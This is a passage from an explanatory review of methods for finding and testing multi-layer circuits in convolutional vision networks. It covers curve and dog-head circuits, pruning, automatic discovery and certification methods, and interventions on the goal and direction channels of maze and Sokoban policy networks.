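Labels based on what a head attends to were no more reliable. Early in OLMo 1B's training, removing the heads that would later focus on the first word of a text reduced accuracy, even though they did not yet focus on it. In Pythia 1B, removing heads that already focused strongly on the previous word did no harm.

Xu's pass rate doesn't apply to convolutional networks, but the comparison with random groups can be used on them, as Hod and colleagues had already shown for single-layer pieces of clusters. Testing a deep circuit this way would require removing its channels in all the layers at once, because Besserve and colleagues found that changing a group in only one layer can leave the output almost unchanged.

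## Following a group through successive layers

To study or remove a group that spans several layers, researchers must work out which channels in one layer belong with which channels in the next. In the first studies of InceptionV1, they did this by hand, one kernel at a time. Automatic methods that use scores have since replaced much of this work. Some select kernels, some select channels, and one works with clusters of activations.

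### From lines to curves

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. Layer conv2d2 has channels for small concentric curves and for lines with short perpendicular strokes. Channels in mixed3a detect single curves, but each also responds weakly to its preferred curve rotated by 180°. The detectors in mixed3b, which according to Olah and colleagues also take input from line detectors, lack this second response.

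Inhibition from early detectors of the opposite orientation can explain why the second response disappears. Suppose an early detector outputs 1 for a piece of curve in its own orientation and 0.3 for one in the opposite orientation, and the later detector looks at three pieces. If the later detector only added the outputs of early detectors that share its orientation, a curve of the opposite orientation would still produce 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. With inhibition, it also subtracts the outputs of the opposite detectors, so that curve produces 3 × (0.3 − 1) = −2.1, which the ReLU turns into zero, while the right curve produces 3 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.1. The weights in the real kernels also vary with the position of each piece, which this example leaves out. When an early and a later detector differ slightly in orientation, the kernel between them often has its strongest weights on the side of the curve where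 the two match best.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this account using a hand-built copy. The researchers used a small program to set the weights of hundreds of channels across five layers, following the algorithm they believed they had found. When they showed both networks synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial detectors approximated the natural ones, but they did not cope well with changes in colour and texture.

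The match shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It can't show that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm, because networks with different weights can respond in the same way. The algorithm is weaker when colour and texture change, whereas the natural detectors largely ignore such changes, so some of the weights that the account leaves out probably provide this robustness.

Hand tracing has also worked for more complex features. Olah and colleagues followed the detection of dog heads through four layers. In three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Channels that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and finally both excite channels that respond to a head facing either way. Deleting the right-facing head-and-neck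 detector makes the network misclassify animals that face right, as expected from this description.

The two pathways inhibit each other, so equal evidence for both directions at the same place roughly cancels out, as it does in the boundary detectors that combine opposite frequency changes. Olah and colleagues therefore compare the circuit to an exclusive "or". They also mention more direct routes from parts of the head to the later detectors. These routes bypass the two pathways, so the diagram is incomplete.

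### Keeping only the kernels that matter

Every hand-drawn circuit leaves out most of the connections that lead into it. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies these omissions and how much of a channel's behaviour survives them. They looked for a small set of kernels that leaves the responses f of one chosen channel as close as possible to the original:

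$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_i \big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big|$$

Here θ stands for all the kernels, and θ̄ for the same kernels with all but a fixed number set to zero. The sum runs over a set of images. The kernels are not retrained, so whatever remains was already in the network.

Trying every possible set of kernels would take too long, so Hamblin and colleagues gave each kernel a score and kept the highest. Their preferred score, ActGrad, multiplies a kernel's contribution a at each position by how sensitive the chosen channel is to that contribution:

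$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\Big|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\Big|$$

H and W are the height and width of the grid. The score estimates how much the response would change without the kernel. In the worked example, channels A and B contributed 37 and 19 to an output of 56. If that output goes straight to the chosen channel with a weight of 1, the two kernels score 37 and 19, and removing either one would lower the response by exactly its score. With a bias of −40, the scores are still 37 and 19, but removing either kernel would lower the response by 16.

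Strong inhibition causes a larger error. Suppose a third kernel contributes −60, so that the sum without a bias is −4 and the ReLU outputs zero. The gradient is then zero, which makes all three scores zero, even though removing the third kernel would raise the output to 56. A kernel therefore scores zero on the images where it switches an intermediate channel off.

Hamblin and colleagues compared ActGrad with two related gradient-based scores and with the average size of a kernel's weights. They tested 60 channels in each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG-11, an Inception network and ResNet-18. For each channel, they scored the kernels on 2,000 random ImageNet images, kept from 99% down to 0.1% of those connected to the channel, and correlated the channel's responses after pruning with its original ones. The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, and all did better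 than weight size, which can be large for kernels that matter elsewhere in the network but not to the channel being tested.

A high correlation is easier to achieve than the stated aim. Correlation ignores changes in scale, and because Hamblin and colleagues took its absolute value, a circuit that flipped the sign of every response would also score 1. Random images contain few examples of anything rare, so a circuit can score well even if it loses responses the channel rarely gives.

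Channels differed widely in how much pruning they tolerated. Hamblin and colleagues examined all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of an AlexNet that they had trained further to push many kernels towards zero. With half of the kernels removed, every channel's responses still correlated above 0.99 with its original responses. With only 0.1% kept, about 81% of the circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the channel, but a few channels still kept their behaviour.

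Channel 56 of AlexNet's third layer, for example, still works after such pruning. Of the 12,864 kernels that precede it, 13 are enough to produce responses highly correlated with the original ones, so one diagram can show the whole circuit back to the pixels. Its strongest path detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre. The usual feature visualisation of this channel suggests something much more complicated, so the diagram is a useful correction, but this circuit is unusually simple.

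### Several circuits behind one channel

The score depends on the images, so researchers can also use it to find the kernels that produce one kind of response. Hamblin and colleagues used it to study channel 9 of the fifth layer, which responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If a hidden visual similarity explained both responses, the same kernels should produce them.

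The researchers pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders. Each sub-circuit kept its own response at levels of pruning that had already damaged the other response. The two sub-circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers split the combined images at random into two mixed halves, the sub-circuits overlapped heavily and preserved the responses to both halves equally well. The same method also separated the responses of a channel for monkey faces and written text.

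This is good evidence against a single hidden similarity, but separate sub-circuits don't always mean separate functions. Hamblin and colleagues used drawings of quarter-circle arcs to examine a channel in the fourth layer that detects concentric circles. A sub-circuit pruned for one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes, but not of other orientations. A sub-circuit pruned for another orientation shared fewer than 10% of its kernels with the first. Yet few people would call a circle detector polysemantic just because it assembles circles from different arcs.

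The difference is whether later layers can use the combination. A circle detector is useful because it combines arcs, but combining terriers with cylinders has no obvious benefit. Pruning can separate the routes into a channel, but it doesn't show whether the channel's purpose is to combine them. The circle detector also responded negatively to right-angled corners, and pruning isolated inhibitory sub-circuits for those too. These presumably help it tell circles from squares, so a circuit that kept only the excitation would be incomplete.

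### From example images to a group of channels

Hamblin and colleagues start from a channel, which someone has to choose first. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from images that share a concept and look for the channels that carry it. They measure what they call functional connectivity, meaning how strongly the activations in one layer influence those in the next on these particular images. For channel m and a channel n in the following layer, the score is

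$$s_{mn}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\,|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m}\Big]$$

The average is over the example images x, and the double bars stand for the overall size of channel n's activations. The score is high only if channel m is active and raises channel n.

The search keeps a fixed number of channels in each layer. It starts with the channels in the first layer that have the highest total scores, then chooses the channels in each following layer that the selected ones influence most. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, updating each layer's selection based on the neighbouring one, until the selection stops changing.

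Suppose channels a and b feed channels d and e, and the circuit may have one channel per layer. The scores are 4 from a to d, 3 from a to e, 5 from b to d and 0 from b to e. The search starts with a, whose total is 7, and selects d. Looking back from d, it replaces a with b and stops. If the score from a to e were 4.5 instead of 3, the search would start with a, select e and stop, although the link from b to d is stronger. The sweeps can improve the first guess, but they don't guarantee the best circuit.

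Rajaram and colleagues first checked the method on the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand, in which window, wheel and car-body channels in mixed4b feed a car detector in mixed4c. The search used 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with five channels per layer. It recovered all four channels and found other car-related channels in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The agreement with an earlier human judgement is encouraging, but the test covers only one circuit, which researchers had already identified as unusually clear.

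For a stricter test, Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a set of images whose parts they knew. Each image shows two ImageNet objects, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, on a plain background. The researchers combined ten objects into 20 pairs and trained InceptionV1 further to name the pair in each image. They then looked for a circuit for each individual object and tried to cut it.

The cut affects only what passes between the circuit's channels in two successive layers. The researchers set the circuit's channels in the earlier layer to zero, computed the later layer, and then restored the normal values of every later-layer channel outside the circuit. Damage can therefore spread only through the circuit's channels in the later layer, which makes this a more specific test than removing the channels outright.

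Cutting randomly chosen channels, or channels linked by large weights, hardly changed accuracy. Cutting the most active channels reduced it on pairs that contained the object, and cutting the circuits from the search reduced it much more. Accuracy on the other pairs rose slightly, because the network wrongly predicted the object less often. After the researchers cut the sports-car circuit, the network still recognized the loafer in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, but it assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the pairs with a loafer.

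These results support both a joint causal effect and specificity, but they come from a network trained on pictures whose two objects never overlap. Such training may produce cleaner divisions than training on ordinary photographs would. The search also favors excitatory channels. Its gradient is negative when one channel suppresses another, so inhibitory channels rank last. On the dog-head circuit, it would probably find the two pathways but miss the inhibition between them.

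Rajaram and colleagues used the same search to find and remove channels that respond to text in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can be misled by written labels. Removing 6% of one layer's connections raised accuracy from 3% to 87% on pictures of traffic lights overlaid with the name of the wrong colour. The group must carry information about the text for its removal to have this effect. But the researchers tried several layers and circuit sizes, so the 87% may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

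### Clusters in place of channels

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) build a graph whose nodes are clusters of activations, because a concept doesn't have to coincide with particular channels. They take images of one class and, starting at the highest layer they want to study, divide each image into regions with similar activations. They then divide each region using the activations of the layer below, and so on down the network.

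They then cut out the regions, enlarge each to the size of a full image, blacken everything around it and run it through the network again. For each layer, they average the activations over positions and group similar regions with k-means. The centre of each cluster, a list of one value per channel, represents a concept. Blackening the surroundings removes context but also gives every region an artificial outline that edge and boundary detectors may respond to.

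To link an earlier concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to distinguish the earlier concept's regions from random images. This gives a direction V in the earlier layer. They then calculate whether a small step along V brings the activations of the later layer closer to the later concept's centre q:

$$S(x)=\nabla\big\lVert f_l(f_j(x))-q\big\rVert\cdot V$$

Here f with the index j computes the activations of the earlier layer, and f with the index l uses them to compute those of the later layer. Suppose the later layer has two channels, the centre is (4, 4), and an image produces the activations (1, 0), which are a distance of 5 from the centre. If a step along V changes the activations to (1.3, 0.4), the distance falls to 4.5, so the earlier concept contributes to the later one.

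Kowal and colleagues traced the class "tow truck" through all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. One cluster in the eighth layer contained wheels and another contained asphalt, and both contributed to a ninth-layer cluster of wheels on a road. In the last layer, the class depended strongly on the trucks but also on a cluster of backgrounds, including roads, trees, people and the cars being towed. A circuit that included only truck parts would therefore miss part of how the network recognises the class.

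The method allows for superposition, since one channel can belong to many clusters. But each link in the graph summarises every path between two layers, so it can't show which kernels carry the effect. Because the method starts from the top, it can find early concepts only inside regions that the later layers have already marked out.

### One image, many circuits

*Granular Concept Circuits* returns to single channels and separates the concepts within one image. The search starts from every channel whose response to the image is among its highest 1% over a large set of images, and it follows each one forward through the network. A link from channel m to channel n has to pass two tests. The first measures how far the activation of n falls when the researchers set m to zero. The second measures how many of the images that most strongly activate m, the set T with index m, also strongly activate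 n:

$$D_{mn}=\max\big(0,\ a_n-a_n^{\,m=0}\big),\qquad F_{mn}=\frac{|T_m\cap T_n|}{|T_m|}$$

The method normalises the first score and keeps only unusually high values. It keeps a link under the second score only if the link's value exceeds the average in the next layer. Both scores ignore inhibition because a channel that suppresses another is given a drop of zero.

The first score measures the effect of removing a channel. In the worked example with a bias of −40, it gives channels A and B a drop of 16 each, whereas ActGrad gives them 37 and 19. The second score is meant to exclude channels that influence each other but represent different things. However, it can also exclude links that combine parts into a new concept. For example, if a wheel detector responds most strongly to bicycles, few of its top images will activate a car detector, even if the car detector relies heavily on wheels.

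A method that requires shared top images will more easily find chains in which each step refines the previous one, and the published examples are consistent with this. In ResNet-50, a circuit for a picture of a peacock begins with blue tones and narrows to blue scales and then to blue decorative patterns. The curve and dog-head circuits change what they represent from step to step, but chains like these can also be deep circuits.

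A picture of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. To test whether such circuits matter, the researchers used 100 ImageNet images and removed the circuits' channels, an equal number of channels outside the circuits, or an equal number chosen at random. The table gives the average output score:

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Outside channels removed | Random channels removed |
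|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly matter more than random channels. But the search begins with channels that respond strongly to the image, while many random channels will barely respond to it, so setting them to zero changes little. Comparing the circuits with equally active channels would have been fairer. Loosening the threshold for links, which adds channels, made little difference to the drop in score, so the test can't show which of the weaker links belong in the circuits.

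In a study with 33 participants, 70% agreed that these circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those of Kowal and colleagues. The method of Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better when the researchers removed or added links in ResNet-50's last block in order of their scores. But that method produces one circuit for a whole set of images, so it can't separate the flags from the clock. The finer circuits have a different problem, which is that strict thresholds can split one concept between several of them.

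### When a part scores higher than the whole

A circuit meant to explain a classification naturally ends at the output for one class. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues to all 1,000 class outputs of AlexNet. They scored every weight by multiplying its contribution by the gradient of the class output, averaged the result over images and removed the lowest-scoring weights first.

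Andrade and Konkle's test replaces the output for one class with the output of its pruned circuit and leaves the outputs for the other 999 classes unchanged. They score the result by circuit substitution accuracy, which is in effect the share of the class's images that the network recognises minus the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the class. Pruning can shift the output up or down, so they also fit a bias for each circuit to maximise this score.

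In a conference abstract from the same project, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) report that circuits needed a median of 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. During pruning, the score often rose above that of the full network, peaking at a median of 188.0% of the unpruned score with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition.

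For example, suppose a picture of a dog provides 10 units of evidence for "dog", other pathways subtract 6, and the output for "cat" is 7. The full network compares 4 with 7 and answers "cat". If pruning removes the inhibition from the dog output only, that output rises to 10 and the answer becomes "dog", which is correct. But the cat output is still inhibited, and it might also have risen if the researchers had substituted pruned circuits for all the classes at once.

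The fitted bias is a simpler explanation. Andrade and Konkle chose circuits using 20 images from each class, so there were 20 images of the target class and 19,980 of other classes. Suppose the full network recognises 10 of the 20 and wrongly assigns 10 of the others to the target class, for a score of 50% − 0.05% = 49.95%. With a higher bias, it might recognise 16 but wrongly assign 400 of the others. The score would then be 80% − 2% = 78%, or 156% of the original, without removing any connections.

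How much of the 188% comes from this effect depends on whether the unpruned output also had a fitted bias. Giving it one would be an easy control. Because no score can exceed 100%, a class can reach 188% of its unpruned score only if that score was 53% or below, so at least half of the classes must have started there. The average unpruned accuracy in the paper by Andrade and Konkle is 52.3%, so many classes would have needed nearly perfect scores after pruning, unless the two analyses used different baselines.

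The paper's own results are more modest. On 30 new images per class, its circuits kept an average of 90.9% of the unpruned network's accuracy, with an average sparsity of 45.3%. If sparsity means the share of connections removed, as the description of the procedure suggests, more than half remained. Pruning stops at different points in the paper and the abstract, so the numbers are compatible, but the 5% figure is not the size of a circuit that does everything the full network does for a class.

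A part that outperforms the whole has not preserved the whole's function, even if it is useful. If the full network mistakes a dog for a cat, a faithful explanation should reproduce the mistake. The aim that Hamblin and colleagues set themselves penalises any change in a channel's responses, in either direction. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, define faithfulness by performance instead:

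$$M(E)-M(E_C)\le\epsilon$$

Here M is a measure such as accuracy, E is the set of all connections, and E_C is the set of connections in the circuit. This condition limits how far performance may fall but not how far it may rise, so a circuit at 188% would pass. Taking the absolute value of the difference would exclude it.

Andrade and colleagues also found that the overlap between circuits for different classes ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of the connections would share about 2.6% of their combined connections, and two that each contain 55% would share about 38%. An overlap below 1% is not surprising for small circuits, but one above 99% can't be chance. If two classes have almost identical circuits, the functional unit is probably something both classes need, so calling it the circuit for either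 class would be misleading.

### Channels without their connections

Żukowska and colleagues object that circuits for vision models have mostly been sets of selected channels or neurons. These sets show which parts matter for a task but not how information travels between them. For example, the car circuit that Rajaram and colleagues found has five channels in each of three layers, so 50 kernels connect neighbouring layers. Rajaram and colleagues' method draws these links in proportion to their scores but does not select which ones belong in the circuit.

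The omission matters most for polysemantic channels. Channel 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, could belong to a circuit for each. Removing the channel would damage both circuits, while removing only its connections to later cat detectors might leave the car circuit intact. Selecting connections solves only part of the problem, because, as Olah and colleagues point out, if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them effectively stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

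To select connections, Żukowska and colleagues run the network on an image and on a copy in which an image-editing model has removed the object and filled in the background. They go through the connections one at a time, replacing each one's value with its value from the edited copy. If the class score hardly changes, they leave the connection out of the circuit. The resulting circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods at comparable faithfulness.

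They tested this on vision transformers, where the components add their outputs to a shared stream. The same intervention would be possible in convolutional layers, because a filter sums its kernels' contributions before the ReLU. In the worked example, one could replace channel A's contribution of 37 with the 77 it contributes on another image, and leave its connections to other channels unchanged. The obstacle is the number of tests, since each kernel would need its own.

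The criticism does not apply to all earlier work. Hamblin and colleagues select kernels, which are the connections between channels, and Andrade and Konkle select individual weights. *Granular Concept Circuits* tests each connection before adding the channel at the other end. The criticism applies fully to methods that only rank channels, and partly to the method of Rajaram and colleagues, which ranks channels by their connections and then keeps the channels.

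### Would other examples give the same circuit?

All these methods depend on the images researchers supply. Rajaram and colleagues showed that their circuits change little when the number of channels per layer increases slightly. Circuits of consecutive sizes always shared at least 85% of their combined channels. This result doesn't show whether the circuits would change with different photographs of the same thing. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues argue that adding or replacing a few examples can change a circuit unpredictably, which suggests that the method has partly fitted the examples instead of the concept.

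The remedy works with any search method. It deletes each example at random with probability p, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this many times. A channel is certified as inside the circuit if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it, and as outside if more than a fraction τ exclude it. Otherwise, the method makes no decision about the channel.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r of the examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all the changed examples, and the search then sees the same images as before. The share of runs that include a channel can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A channel that starts above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

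$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets round down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. Four changes can lower the share by at most 34 percentage points, from 90% to 56%, while five could lower it to 49%. The guarantee has a small probability of error, because the researchers estimate the shares from a limited number of runs. It also requires heavy deletion: with p = 0.9, each run uses on average only a tenth of the images, and with p = 0.5 the same threshold would not guarantee stability against even one change.

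Anani and colleagues tested this on two ResNets, a vision transformer and a language model. For the class "African crocodile", the certified circuit kept a channel for teeth, left out an unstable one for birds, and reached 94% accuracy. On unusual images, such as altered or deliberately difficult photographs, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer channels. These are best-case figures, but they suggest that circuits can often do without unstable channels.

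A stable channel is not necessarily relevant to the concept. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile shows water, a water channel will survive random deletion of images as reliably as a channel for teeth. The certificate also covers only a few changes to one collection, and a new collection from another source might differ in every image. Passing the test is a reasonable minimum for a proposed circuit, and a channel that fails needs other evidence before anyone counts it as part of the group.

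## Intervening on a whole group: maze and Sokoban networks

Most of these methods score channels or connections one at a time. Whether several channels do a job together becomes clear only when someone changes them together. Suppose channels a and b both have the value 1 and feed a third channel:

$$y=\max(0,\ a+b-0.5)$$

The output is 1.5. Removing either channel lowers it to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0. Now suppose the threshold is higher:

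$$y=\max(0,\ a+b-1.5)$$

The output is 0.5, and removing either channel is enough to bring it down to 0.

In the first case, either channel can keep y active by itself, while in the second, y needs both. The interaction score from the earlier example, which subtracts the two separate losses from the joint loss, is the same in both cases: 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 in the first and 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 in the second. The scores differ only when they are calculated from a decision instead of the size of y. Suppose a game-playing network moves right whenever y is above 0.3. In the first case, removing one channel doesn't stop the move but removing both does, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the second, removing either channel or both stops the move, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

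Neither result shows that the channels share a function. Channel a might respond to food on the right and channel b to an exit on the right. Removing both can show that one can stand in for the other, or that the move depends on both, even though they detect different things. To find out what a group represents, researchers have to replace its activations with ones that represent something else and check whether the behaviour changes to match. This is easiest in simple games, where they know what is on every square.

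### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put.

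During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares in the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The cheese's position therefore competes with an attraction to the corner, and no group of channels that tracks the cheese could account for everything the mouse does.

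To find such a group, the researchers looked at a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network, where each channel is a 16×16 grid. When they moved the cheese, a patch of positive activations moved with it in eleven of the channels. They chose the group by looking at these activations, without using the weights.

They then used resampled ablation to test whether the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese. If so, replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved there. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

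We wouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, because a new cheese position often requires the same first step, and the mouse ignores some cheese anyway. The 11% is more informative because it shows that the channels also carry something that varies between mazes with the same cheese position, though this has a smaller effect on decisions.

A second experiment makes the group look less specific. On 30 mazes, the researchers measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random:

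| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Keeping the cheese in place reduced the effect of the cheese-tracking channels by only 30%. It did not reduce the effect of the random channels at all, so cheese position matters more to the chosen group. But if the group carried nothing else, the remaining effect of 0.88% should have been close to zero, and it is larger than the effect of the random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse in general.

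The two experiments disagree partly because they measure different things, as in the example with channels a and b. The table averages small shifts in probability over the whole maze, including corridors where there is little to decide. The earlier test counts only changed decisions at a fork, where the position of the cheese matters most. The eleven channels seem to affect these decisions mainly through the position of the cheese, but it would be wrong to say that they represent nothing else.

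### Redirecting the mouse

If the channels mark where the cheese is, writing a false mark into them should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the eleven channels, channel 55, to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

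To measure how well this works, they calculated how likely the mouse was to take the direct route to each square. A longer route is less likely merely because it has more steps, so they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities π along the t steps:

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here s is the square the mouse is on at each step, and a is the action that keeps it on the route. They removed the cheese from the maze and targeted each square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average probability was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, with +1.0 in each channel. The difference compounds over a route. If each step of a ten-step route had these probabilities, the mouse would complete it without a wrong move 1.3% of the time with channel 55 edited and 2.6% of the time with all eleven edited.

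Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find. The same comparison can test any proposed group, because imitating the activations of a complete group should have about the same effect as changing the input. An imperfect imitation could also explain part of the gap, since one large value differs from the pattern that real cheese produces.

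The edits were less reliable the further the target was from the route between the mouse's starting square in the bottom left and the top right corner. They were also less reliable in larger mazes. They still raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance from the route, but that probability was lower to begin with for squares further away. Resampling had the same weakness. When the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The mouse also tends to ignore real cheese that is far from the corner, so the channels probably still track a distant target, but other parts of the network give it less weight.

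Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing one of the network's goals. A more modest description is that the channels represent the position of the cheese, which the rest of the network then uses. Experiments that redirect the mouse can't distinguish between these descriptions, because a mouse mistaken about the cheese's location would behave like one whose goal has moved.

Another of their experiments supports the modest description. They recorded the whole layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference. It should have strengthened the mouse's attraction to cheese if the vector represented the strength of that attraction, but it would give the network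 no new information if the vector only signals that there is cheese at a certain place. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese, so this account is also incomplete.

All eleven channels track the cheese's location, but later layers evidently use them differently. Editing channel 88 redirects the mouse in much the same way as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 has a strong effect only in certain parts of the maze.

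### "Go up" and "go right"

The same network has channels in its last convolutional layer that are easier to interpret, because they indicate which direction the mouse should go. The activations of channel 121, summed over all positions, are high when the mouse should go up to reach the cheese, and those of channel 73 are high when it should go right. As long as the cheese is in its training region, a sum above 30 in channel 121 means that the way to the cheese almost certainly leads up.

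Outside that region, the channels still direct the mouse, but often not towards the cheese. The clearest example is channel 73, at decision squares where its sum is above 30. With the cheese in the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, and this was always the way to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, it still went right in 98% of mazes, but this led to the corner in 65% and to the cheese in only 33%. The labels "the cheese is to the right" and "go right" fit the channel equally well on mazes like those in training, and only other mazes show that "go right" is correct.

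Setting channel 121 to zero supports this reading. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where a tendency to go up is usually unhelpful, the unmodified network found the cheese in 40% and the modified one in 52%. The modified network succeeded where the original failed in 15.7% of the mazes and failed where the original succeeded in only 3.5%, so the improvement isn't just noise. Many ablation tests look only for damage and would have missed this channel's effect in these mazes.

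Removing a larger group was less informative. Setting 16 important channels of this layer to zero changed many action probabilities in one maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The remaining channels may carry the same information. Zero is also hard to interpret for some channels, such as channel 7, which normally ranges from about 20 to 55.

### Several targets, shared channels

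A network may have channels dedicated to its target because it has only one target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network with five convolutional layers, trained on a related game. The player must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels were active for all four objects, with no separate group for each, and their average activation differed according to which object was the target.

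In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the player collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. Nobody could have predicted these values. Such a shift may also put the network in a state that never occurs in play.

Another test used values within the normal range. In these channels, strongly negative activations mark the areas the player still has to visit. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross always sent the player into the fourth. By removing channels from the intervention one at a time, the researchers found that 13 of the 32 were enough to keep the player out of an arm every time, whichever object was there. Leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

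This group meets the criterion of joint effect better than the cheese channels do, because no smaller part of it works as well. But removing channels in a different order might have left a different set, so these 13 channels may not be the only such group. The group marks places worth visiting, whatever is in them, which is different from what one would guess by looking for a "blue key" group.

Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers didn't separate the objects either. Like the channels, their features had different levels for different objects, so the sharing is unlikely to be an accident of how features line up with channels. The results come mostly from one stage in the training of one small network, and it is unknown whether larger networks do the same.

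### A network that stores its plan in channels

The maze experiments show what a group represents but reveal little about how its channels are connected. Research on a network that plays Sokoban covers both. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network trained only by reward plans ahead. A revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

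An encoder of two convolutional layers processes a picture of the board. It is followed by three ConvLSTM layers, which have a memory. Each keeps a hidden state of 32 channels, making 96 in all, and each channel has one value per square of the board. Before every move, the network runs through these three layers three times, which makes nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick. A small fully connected network then uses the last hidden state to choose the move, and the ConvLSTM layers keep their memory for the next move.

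On each tick, a layer updates its hidden state h with the help of a second memory c, called the cell state:

$$c=f\odot c_{\text{prev}}+i\odot j,\qquad h=o\odot\tanh(c)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication square by square and channel by channel. The layer computes each of the four gates i, j, f and o by convolving the encoder's output, the hidden state of the layer below and its own previous hidden state, then applying a function that limits the range of the result. The lowest layer uses the top layer's hidden state instead of one from below. Because the gates multiply one another, one can block what another would let through.

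Taufeeque and colleagues tested which parts of the network matter by replacing each with its average value. Replacing f lowered the share of levels solved by less than 3%, but replacing i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any levels. They therefore focused on the hidden state and the kernels that update it. These kernels link channels across layers and ticks, so a group in this network extends through time as well as depth.

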